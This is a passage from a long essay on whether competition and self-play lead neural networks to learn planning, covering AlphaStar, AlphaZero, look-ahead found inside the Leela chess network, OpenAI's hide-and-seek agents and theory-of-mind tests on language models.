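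There is less evidence on irreversibility. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of agent on Mini PacMan, in which a player eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Most moves are reversible, although being caught ends the episode. Using probes, they found little sign that the agent represented a route for the rest of the episode, but they could predict fairly well which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps. These results are preliminary and come from probes alone, without edits to confirm that the agent uses this information. Unlike Sokoban, Mini PacMan also has moving pursuers, which make distant plans less useful. Sokoban with boxes that the agent could pull as well as push would be a cleaner test.

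## Self-play and populations of opponents in Go, chess and StarCraft

The Sokoban agent learned to plan without an opponent. Opponents might still encourage planning, because an opponent that also learns can keep making the task harder. Programs that train against copies of themselves play chess and Go better than any human. But the best evidence of look-ahead inside a game-playing network comes from a chess network that learned from the results of a search procedure written by programmers, so it is hard to tell how much the opponents contributed to the look-ahead.

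### Go with one colour

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, imagine someone playing alone with only the black stones. The best solution is to place them all along the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player, whose white stones interfere with this plan, produces a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

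Leibo and colleagues think that much AI research is like the one-colour game. A lone agent becomes only as clever as its environment requires, so researchers have to keep building harder environments. In nature, each species or individual is part of the environment of others, and when one changes its behaviour, the others face a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of problems an autocurriculum. For example, if Black learns a new attack, White's usual defence loses more often. White learns from its wins and losses to try a different defence, which makes Black's attack less useful. Neither player needs a separate incentive to explore.

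They count Humphrey's ratchet as an autocurriculum, though in the version they describe it stops when anatomy prevents brains from growing any larger.

The Go example shows that a fixed task eventually stops providing new problems to learn from, but it doesn't show that only other players can supply them. POET and PAIRED also generate new problems, without placing a rival in the agent's environment. A steady supply of new problems also need not favour look-ahead, because White might respond to each new attack by learning another well-tuned habit.

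### Cycles and the StarCraft league

An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies. If one player of rock-paper-scissors mostly chooses rock, the other learns to choose paper, the first switches to scissors, and the second switches to rock. Both keep adapting without learning anything that lasts. Leibo and colleagues add that forgetting can cause the same problem in other games. An agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy can lose to it again, so successful self-play systems usually include many older versions of the agent among its opponents.

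DeepMind's AlphaStar had to deal with such cycles in StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained it in a league of twelve learning agents:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's "races", trained to beat every opponent in the league. They met the opponents that gave them the most trouble more often.
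- Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses.
- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which produced almost 900 players in 44 days. DeepMind (2019) compared the exploiters to friends who practise a strategy to expose a player's flaws, even if that strategy would not win against everyone.

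Smaller experiments on one map compared ways of choosing opponents. The table gives each agent's Elo rating and its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions. A lead of 200 Elo points means an expected score of about 76 percent.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
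| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

In StarCraft II, training AlphaStar only against its current version produced a strong agent, but it lost more often than not to at least one of its predecessors. The best mixture of current and past opponents gave a rating of 1,540, and adding both kinds of exploiter (agents trained to find weaknesses in other agents) raised it to 1,824. The full AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of rated human players.

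AlphaStar's skill came partly from human data. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, and during later training it was penalized for straying too far from human play. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149. An adapting opponent can make a new strategy worthwhile without making it easier to find. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it starts building aircraft before it knows how to use them, so it is unlikely to discover a good air strategy by chance.

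AlphaStar's network chooses actions without a search procedure, so it would be useful to examine for planning that arose under competition. Vinyals and colleagues measured how well it played, but those measurements don't show whether it represents future actions or has a very large set of good responses.

### AlphaZero's built-in search

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each possible move and predicts the result of the game. The search then plays out many possible continuations, favouring moves to which the network gave a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, or that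 it has rarely tried.

AlphaZero chooses the moves for both sides this way. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where *z* is the actual result and **π** is the set of move probabilities produced by the search, based on how often it visited each move. The first term improves the prediction of the result, the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to those of the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters, θ, from becoming too large.

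Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 0.6 and a quiet knight move 0.2. The search finds that the capture loses the queen two moves later, and it makes 70 percent of its visits to the knight move. Training then raises the network's probability for the knight move towards 0.7. The improved network guides the next search, which can look further along the better lines.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, after four hours of training, and the fully trained version lost none of their 100 games. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero looks ahead because its designers wrote a search procedure for it. Researchers have to remove the search and study the network alone to find out whether training also produced look-ahead.

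### Looking for future moves inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. They examined the part of its network that proposes moves, which has 15 layers. The network stores separate information for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could alter what it stored for one square at a time.

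The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with one winning first move, and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, the third move counting both players' turns.

In the first test, the researchers made a small change to the board in each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced its stored information for one square with that from the altered board. Doing this in layer 10 to the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Excluding that square,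 the first move's landing square and the changed square, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. It has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. Cutting only the connection between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and had a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a probe on a network with random parameters.

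This is good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in some positions. It is weak evidence of how often Leela does so, because the researchers chose puzzles that were likely to need look-ahead. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the rest.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network looks ahead to the fifth and seventh moves too, though the signs for the seventh were faint. Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play in each puzzle, but Cruz also studied positions with two about equally good first moves. Disturbing the information about the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that it compares them. The effects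 varied greatly with the type of position, and one component of the network mattered more when checkmate was near. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching as an explanation.

### Correct plans that the network does not follow

A network can compute a good line of play and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same Leela network would have played after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but no longer did by the final layer. The researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found similar patterns. Their probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles.

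The final layers tended to replace sacrifices and other forcing moves with safer ones. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the network's activity in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The same change raised its success rate on ordinary puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, but also made it fail some it had solved before.

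In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network assigned that move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. They traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to a pawn's defensive role. They also found that the network mostly processes candidate moves in parallel.

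These mistakes make it harder to say whether Leela is a mesa-optimizer. The network also predicts who will win, and when Sandmann and colleagues used this prediction to evaluate the position after each possible move, it favoured the correct move in 97 percent of forgotten puzzles. The network's choice of move therefore doesn't simply follow its own estimate of the result, and look-ahead seems to be one of several influences on that choice.

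### How much the search in training explains

Leela was trained to predict the output of a search, which directly rewarded learning to look ahead. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles and found that, on average, 93.1 percent of its visits went to the correct move. A network that could anticipate the search's result would therefore score well on such positions.

The version of Leela in these experiments did not play its own training games either. According to Jenner and colleagues, it learned from records of an earlier model's searches. Opponents that adapted influenced it only through those records. This resembles Hubinger and colleagues' case of a model that has to predict humans, except that Leela had to predict a search program.

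The records do not explain everything, because they showed how often the search had visited each first move but not the lines it had examined. The network still had to learn during training how to use future moves. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) took a more direct approach, writing out whole search trees as text and training a language model to reproduce them. Its developers taught that model the steps of the search, while Leela received only the answers.

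Self-play without search would be a better test of what opponents contribute. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a Leela network this way for about two thousand steps. Its accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent on 100,000 puzzles and from 77 to 81 percent on checkmates in four, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. Most of the improvement came from puzzles where the starting network had already ranked the right move second or third. Self-play recovered none of the solutions that the starting network had given a probability below about 5 percent.

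That result depended on a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising. Without the penalty, the network settled on a single opening line. It became better at short checkmates but much worse at long ones, and its chance of producing a complete checkmate in five fell to 7 percent of its original level. In this experiment, competition alone weakened the skill that seems to need the most look-ahead. But the researchers started with a network that had already learned from search and did not examine its internal plans, so they could not show whether self-play would create look-ahead from scratch.

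In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a network trained on human games to imitate players of any chosen strength. The network relied more on its deeper layers when imitating stronger players. This shift was no greater for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one, though one would expect it to be if deeper layers were simply looking further ahead. Litman did not test for representations of future moves. Running Jenner's tests on three copies of one network, one trained on search results, one on human games and one on search-free self-play, would separate the effects of each kind of training.

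### Whether a board-game opponent is social

Biologists who attribute large brains to social life usually mean more than competition. An animal in a stable group may remember who helped it, form alliances, and punish cheats. A chess program in self-play does none of this, because one player's gain is the other's loss, which leaves nothing to cooperate over, and there is no third player to ally with. Each game also starts afresh, so a player cannot acquire a reputation.

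AlphaStar's main agents learned to do well against a mixture of opponents in their league, not to maintain relationships with particular ones. The league therefore had many players but was not a society. When AlphaStar played humans online, it had no information about who they were, and it played under an anonymous account. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games did not measure how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later added opponent modelling, which helps an agent respond to what its opponent is doing during a game. Responding to an opponent in this way is a kind of social skill, but predators also need it when stalking prey.

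Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, make a similar distinction. They use "collective living" for interactions in which individual identity doesn't matter, and their example of an arms race is the one between cheetahs and their prey. In social relationships, individuals know one another, which makes reciprocity possible. Individuals can then benefit from cheating, detecting cheats and avoiding detection.

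By this standard, the opponent in self-play is more like a predator, and Dunbar and Shultz treat predators as part of the ecological problem that group living solves. Unlike a predator, the opponent comes from the same population as the learner. Self-play therefore tests Humphrey's ratchet without most of the social life in which he thought it operated.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also doubt that two-player zero-sum games can keep producing new problems. They cite earlier work showing that, as players improve, the range of competitive strategies narrows to a small set in which each beats some and loses to others. New experience then becomes scarce. Leibo, who worked on both papers, was more hopeful in 2019, when he and his colleagues wrote that self-play seemed able to keep producing innovations in games as large as Go and chess. Both views can be right if players of a large game can keep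 improving for a long time before the strategies narrow.

### Diplomacy and shared resources

The board game Diplomacy is closer to what biologists mean by social life. Seven players control European powers, negotiate in private and reveal their moves at the same time. They need allies to make progress, but any player can break a promise. Each player has to judge whom to trust and how a betrayal will affect later negotiations.

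Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy in 2022. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) describes it as a language model combined with a separate planning algorithm. Like AlphaZero, Cicero is poor evidence that playing against opponents leads networks to develop planning, because its designers supplied the planner. Its language model had also learned from human text, which is full of promises, threats and alliances.

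Researchers have also trained groups of agents whose interests partly conflict. On a shared pasture, for example, each herder gains by adding another animal, but if everyone does so, the grass runs out. Leibo and colleagues describe a 2018 simulation in which some agents learned to punish those that took too much of a shared resource. Punishment creates a new problem, because each agent does better if others do the punishing. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a series of such problems could form an autocurriculum.

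So far this is more a proposal than a result. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that learning in these simulations usually settles into a fixed pattern or a repeating cycle. An agent could also learn to punish greedy neighbours out of habit, without predicting what they will do next. Experiments that evolve strategies for repeated dilemmas test reciprocity more directly, because the same players meet many times.

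### Language models that play against themselves

Researchers have recently begun to train language models through self-play. In Liu and colleagues' method, SPIRAL, one model plays both sides of three text-based games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker called Kuhn Poker, and a simple negotiation game. The only reward is the result of the game. The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning, none of which appeared in training. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model.

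| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 34.0% |
| Imitating a stronger model at Kuhn Poker | 37.4% |
| Imitating a stronger model at all three games | 39.7% |
| Self-play at Kuhn Poker | 43.4% |
| Self-play at all three games | 44.5% |

Training against fixed opponents worked less well because the model learned to exploit their weaknesses. This supports Leibo's argument that a model learns more from an opponent that adapts than from a static one. The variety of games mattered less, since Kuhn Poker alone provided most of the improvement.

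The games are too simple to require much look-ahead. A hand of Kuhn Poker ends after two or three decisions. Liu and colleagues found that the models carried over habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values. The models had probably already seen these habits in human text, and self-play may have taught them to use them more often. A Llama model already trained to follow instructions improved by only 2.0 points. The reasoning appears in the models' written output, so it doesn't show whether self-play changed any planning inside the network.

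Even with competition, when training did not correct for the different chances of winning in each role, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps and their performance on other tasks suffered. *Stratagem* (2026) identifies a related problem, that rewarding only the final result teaches a model tricks specific to the game. Its method gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning is abstract and develops from turn to turn, and it improved results in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. *GameSmith* (2026) extends self-play to synthesised games. This combines an adapting opponent with variety like Procgen's, so a gain could come from either.

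## Hide-and-seek in a varied physical world

In Go and chess, the opponent improves but the board stays the same. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put learning opponents into a simulated physical world that also changed from game to game. The agents learned to build forts, use ramps to climb over walls and ride on boxes, although they received no direct reward for touching these objects. Both the opponents and the surroundings seem to have contributed to this behavior. It is unknown whether the agents planned any of it.

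### The game

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among randomly placed walls and rooms, with three to nine movable boxes and two movable ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An agent sees other agents and objects only if they are in front of it and in its line of sight.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward. After that, the hiders gain a point at each step if all of them are out of sight and lose a point if the seekers can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward. Agents also receive a penalty for straying too far outside the play area.

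The agents trained by self-play. One network controlled all the players on both teams, though each player had its own memory and view. A second network, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. It received information about the whole world, including hidden objects, but the agents used the critic only in training and acted without it.

### Six stages

Each team's successes changed the problem the other team faced, as in the autocurricula Leibo and colleagues described. Once the hiders could shut themselves in, chasing them no longer worked, so the seekers had a reason to use ramps.

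| Stage | Total games played | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| Fort building | About 25 million | Hiders move boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into forts |
| Ramp defence | About 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area |
| Box surfing | About 380 million | Seekers ride boxes to the forts |
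| Surf defence | Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

In a separate test of training scale, the agents learned ramp defence after 132.3 million games, or 34 hours of training. Agents trained with batches a quarter of the size never learned it.

Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. But their simulator let an agent move itself even when it was off the ground, and any box it was holding moved with it. Seekers learned to drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the fort. In response, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes first. Teams of two and three hiders locked 25 and 36 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and small teams often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues doubt that further stages would appear, because the world has only a limited number of useful strategies.

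### Less variety, fewer stages

The researchers also trained agents in simpler versions of the game.

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
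| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

All seven versions had opponents that kept learning, so competition alone did not guarantee a long series of strategies. In two of the versions that stopped at two stages, the hiders carried boxes around as shields instead of building forts.

The large drop came from removing the walls. Random walls make each game different, but they also give hiders something to build against and seekers something to climb over, so removing them takes away both variety and useful structures. A version with the same walls in every game would separate these effects. The closest available is a simpler "quadrant" game, in which the inner walls stay in place but the doors change position between games. Agents there still went through the first four stages, which suggests that walls can be useful without varying much. But other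 things still varied, including where the agents started.

*AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022) gives better evidence that the surroundings matter. It used a larger quadrant game and added a "teacher", a network that chose where the boxes and ramp would start. The rules and the agents' rewards were the same in every condition. With random starting positions, agents reached ramp use in 60 percent of runs and ramp defence in 25 percent. With a teacher that favoured games whose results the critic predicted badly, they reached both in every run. A teacher that favoured games on which two critics' predictions differed did almost as well, at 100 and 89 percent. A third teacher, which favoured games where a copy of the agent would act differently from the original, raised ramp defence only to 36 percent. Some of these percentages may come from as few as eight runs, but the gap between 25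 and 100 percent is large. Opponents made the later strategies worthwhile, and the physical situations in which agents practised strongly affected whether they found them.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, reproduced all four stages of the quadrant game with a different learning algorithm. Their method restarted games from situations the agents had already visited, favouring those where the estimated result was uncertain or changing quickly. While the hiders were learning to build forts, for example, the method usually started them inside the room. It halved the experience the agents needed compared with ordinary self-play. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) is a much looser test, because it added flying agents and designed new rewards.

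### Curiosity instead of competition

Baker and colleagues rewarded some agents for novelty to see what they would learn without opponents. An agent received 0.1/√*N* for reaching a situation for the *N*th time, so a first visit earned 0.1 and a hundredth visit earned 0.01.

The result depended on which features of the boxes defined a situation. When only their positions counted, a lone agent explored widely and moved the boxes a lot. When their rotation and speed also counted, it moved them much less, probably because it could find new situations without moving them as much. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says that the curious agents moved objects around with no apparent aim, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

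This comparison removes competition but also changes the reward. A shelter helps hiders earn their reward but has no inherent value to an agent rewarded for novelty. A fairer test would keep the reward for staying hidden and train the hiders against a seeker that never learned. If they still built forts, then at least fort building would not require an adapting opponent.

### Five tests of transfer

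Baker and colleagues next tested whether the skills carried over to tasks an agent did alone. They compared networks trained on hide-and-seek with networks trained by curiosity and networks with no earlier training. In four of the tasks, all the agents received further training. In the counting task, the researchers froze the network and trained only a small classifier on its memory.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
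|---|---|
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than the curiosity network |
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order found by trial | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the untrained network, but slower to learn |

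The shelter task is the most revealing because it closely resembles building a fort. Yet long practice in hide-and-seek gave the agent no advantage over a network trained from scratch. That network learned to build shelters without an opponent when the researchers rewarded it for doing so.

Baker and colleagues then ran the same tests on copies of the network saved at each of the six stages. On the two tasks of moving boxes into place, a copy from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as later ones. But memory and navigation improved, and the copy from the last stage was 20 percent better than the first at locking a box and finding its way back. This pattern resembles Milton's account of foraging monkeys more than Humphrey's account of social lookahead, even though the training was competitive.

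The seekers needed about 100 million games to learn to use a ramp, though Danny Lange, a computer scientist at Unity Technologies who was not involved in the project, told Quanta Magazine that the systems had worked out "so quickly" how to use tools, and wondered whether they might invent a ladder. An agent that could work out in advance what moving a box would achieve should also have had a head start on sheltering a cylinder. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents have the "latent skill" to move objects precisely but cannot use it in other settings without much more training.

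These results count against a general ability to plan with tools, but they don't rule out planning that works only in hide-and-seek. The researchers also replaced the network's final layer before each test, so even an agent that planned would have had to relearn how to turn its plans into actions.

### Foresight or habit

Habit alone, without foresight, could lead a hider to build a fort before the seekers can move. The learning algorithm discounts future reward by only 0.2 percent per step, so a reward that arrives 96 steps after an action still counts for about 83 percent of its value. Training can therefore strengthen a habit of pushing boxes into doorways because it leads to reward later, even if the network represents nothing about the future when it acts. Kanitscheider and Edwards similarly describe agents in this game making discoveries when they happen to move an object in a useful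 way.

Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many objects the agents locked. They did not look for plans inside the network. *Visual Hide and Seek* (2019) examined the internal representations of hiders in a different version of the game. It found signs that hiders had learned to recognize whether they were visible at that moment, especially when they had some weakness to overcome.

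The methods Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban agent would suit this question. Researchers could train a probe to predict during the preparation phase where each box will end up, then edit that information and see whether the hider builds somewhere else. Comparing the versions with and without walls would test whether the surroundings affect planning as well as tool use. Computing time is less of an obstacle than it was in 2019. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, ran a version of the game at 1.9 million steps a second on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 31.7 billion steps that Baker's agents needed to reach ramp defence would take under five hours to simulate, not counting the time to train the network.

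Walls and pursuers together may favour planning. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated prey trying to reach safety while a predator chased them. Some prey planned by searching through up to 5,000 future states before each move. Others picked a complete route that had worked before and followed it to the end. The two kinds survived about equally often in open spaces and in very cluttered ones. Planning had a clear advantage where open and cluttered areas were mixed, because the prey could use obstacles to hide from the predator or mislead it.

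The predator in these simulations did not learn, so planning was useful even without an arms race. But the prey without planning could not change course when the predator did. A hide-and-seek agent can react at every step, so it might do well without planning. Mugan and MacIver also built planning into the prey, so their study is about when planning is useful rather than when a network will learn it.

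### Predators, rivals and teammates

Hiders and seekers look like prey and predators. Biologists usually treat predators as part of the ecological environment, but the ecological intelligence hypothesis hardly covers them. In *Predator-Prey Interactions as Drivers of Cognitive Evolution*, Wooster, Whiting and colleagues point out that the hypothesis concentrates on plant food and variable surroundings, and they propose a separate "Predatory Intelligence Hypothesis". They argue that hunting and escaping drive an arms race that improves cognition on both sides. They cite guppies, whose brains grew larger under heavy predation, and prey species with armour or spines, which tend to have smaller brains. However, sticklebacks exposed to predators evolved smaller brains.

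Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species*, classify arms races by whether the two sides face the same task and whether they belong to the same species. Hiders and seekers have different tasks, as predators and prey do, but a single network learns both. In this respect they resemble rival groups of one species. Ashton, Kennedy and Radford (2020), in *Interactions with conspecific outsiders as drivers of cognitive evolution*, argue that the social intelligence hypothesis should include such rivals, and note that members of one species can both threaten and be threatened, while predator and prey are different species. The evidence for their proposal is limited. A test in Australian magpies, *Extragroup interactions are not related to cognitive performance in a group-living passerine*, found no link between the two.

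The shared network also fits Humphrey's ratchet, but it was not essential, because agents with separate networks reached all six stages after more training.

Teammates are closer to what biologists mean by social partners. Hiders often fetched separate boxes for the same fort, and in one quadrant game a hider passed a box to its partner while the other brought in the ramp. But teammates always received the same reward, so they had no reason to cheat or choose their allies carefully. They also shared one network, which made them more like workers in an insect colony than monkeys in a troop.

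In animals, the effects of predators and companions are hard to separate. *Why direct effects of predation complicate the social brain hypothesis* (2016) argues that predators may select for both larger brains and group living, so the two would correlate even if social life had no effect on brains. In a simulation, researchers can remove the companions and keep the pursuers. Baker and colleagues did this in the versions with walls, and the agents still reached all six stages, so teammates were not necessary for tool use.

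Adding food further mixed ecological and social pressures. In one version, hiders could eat only while their whole team was hidden, and they learned to build forts around the food. In another, hiding earned no reward. Seekers were rewarded only for eating, and hiders only for stopping them. This competition over food still led to tool use. During the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes, although the researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

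### Players that already know about ramps

*AgentGarten* (2026) revisited hide-and-seek with agents built on a pretrained model. One hider prepared the scene, then one seeker took its turn. Both saw only images from their own viewpoint and acted by writing short Python programs. After every five games, each side reviewed its attempts and wrote down lessons for the next round. Hiders built a shelter by round 4, and seekers used a ramp to cross walls by round 10 (within about 50 games).

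*AgentGarten* warns against comparing this directly with the millions of games in 2019, because its agents already had general knowledge of objects and tools and mainly had to learn how to apply it in this world. If an agent starts out knowing what a ramp is for, its behavior reveals little about whether competition could have taught it that.

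## Language models and learning from text written by people

Language models are first trained to predict the next word of existing text, a stage called pretraining. This stage involves no competing with opponents or searching for food. But people wrote much of the text, and their words depend on what they and their characters believe, want and try to hide. A network that can infer these things should predict the text better, so pretraining may indirectly exert social pressure. The evidence supports part of this argument. Language models do learn to track characters' beliefs, though not reliably, and some select a word in advance of writing it. But the mechanism researchers have found for tracking beliefs also handles photographs and computer code, so social pressure may not be what produced it.

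### A false belief and the next word

Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of *T* tokens, pretraining adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the average loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where *p*<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss, and a confident wrong one adds a lot.

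Suppose the training data contains this story: "Nadia puts her keys in the drawer and goes out. Omar moves them to the bowl. Nadia comes home and looks for her keys in the". The next word is "drawer", because Nadia doesn't know that Omar moved the keys. Here are the losses of two hypothetical models on that word, using natural logarithms.

| What the model tracks | Probability of "drawer" | Probability of "bowl" | Loss |
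|---|---|---|---|
| Where the keys are | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.61 |
| Where the keys are and where Nadia thinks they are | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.22 |

Training favours the second model. The same reasoning applies to aims and lies, because what a thief tells a detective depends on what the thief wants the detective to believe.

The pressure may be weak, though. If one word in 10,000 depends on a false belief in this way, tracking beliefs lowers the average loss by only about 0.00014 per word. Grammar and common phrases affect far more words, so a network should learn those first. It could also predict "drawer" without representing Nadia's beliefs, by using a rule that people in stories look for things in the first place mentioned.

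### Inferring who wrote a text

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of other people in the text. He also argues that these representations affect what the model writes next.

Andreas illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed both, including the contradictions. Each article had one author, whom the text did not identify. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each. A linear probe identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When he started the network in the average state for the first type of author, its text matched that type's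 beliefs 89 percent of the time.

The social pressure is unusually strong in the encyclopedia because it contains little to learn except who believes what. Andreas also describes an experiment on real text, in which other researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. The activity of one neuron was enough to tell positive film reviews from negative ones with 92 percent accuracy. The researchers could make the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews by holding that neuron at a high or low value.

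Andreas does not conclude that a language model is itself an agent with these beliefs. The encyclopedia network's articles contradict one another because the network models several kinds of author without being any of them.

### How pretraining differs from social life

The text in a training set does not change as a network gets better at predicting it, so pretraining has nothing like Humphrey's ratchet. Newer training sets include text written by earlier models, but this feedback between generations of models is slow and hardly resembles a rival learning to counter one's last move.

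Pretraining does not reward a network for outwitting anyone. The network lowers its loss in the same way whether it predicts a liar's next sentence or the next line of a bus timetable. Humphrey's apes had to choose their own actions and deal with how others responded, whereas a network's predictions in pretraining do not change the text it learns from.

Much of the text is also about the physical world. Knowledge of how things behave helps a model predict recipes, repair manuals and chemistry papers, and knowledge of which trees fruit in which month would help it predict a field guide to Milton's forest. The loss weights every token equally, so pretraining mixes ecological and social content in whatever proportions the developers happen to collect.

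Novels in the pretraining data describe people who have reputations and allies but don't adapt to the reader. Pretraining therefore involves much of the relationship tracking that Dunbar thought large brains were for, but not the live contest that Humphrey thought required lookahead. Self-play in chess differs in both respects, because the opponent adapts but has no reputation or allies.

A network can model planners well without being a planner. For example, it could predict many of an expert's chess moves from familiar patterns without searching for good moves. As Hubinger and colleagues suggested, it might come to reuse its model of planners to do its own planning, but it does not need to do this to predict well.

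### False-belief tests and shallow cues

Psychologists use stories like Nadia's to test theory of mind in children. Interest in testing language models with them grew when the psychologist Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new stories, to avoid any that models might have memorized. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-old children do.

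Small changes to the stories cast doubt on what the models had learned. In one standard story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 still attributed the false belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, so it may have had trouble with the bag's transparency rather than with the character's belief. But models also struggled with more ordinary variations. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, cite a 2025 study that varied who entered, left, spoke and moved objects, then searched for the stories that were hardest for models. On those, GPT-4o scored 9 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored zero. Both models date from 2024,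 and adults also fail some altered versions of these tests.

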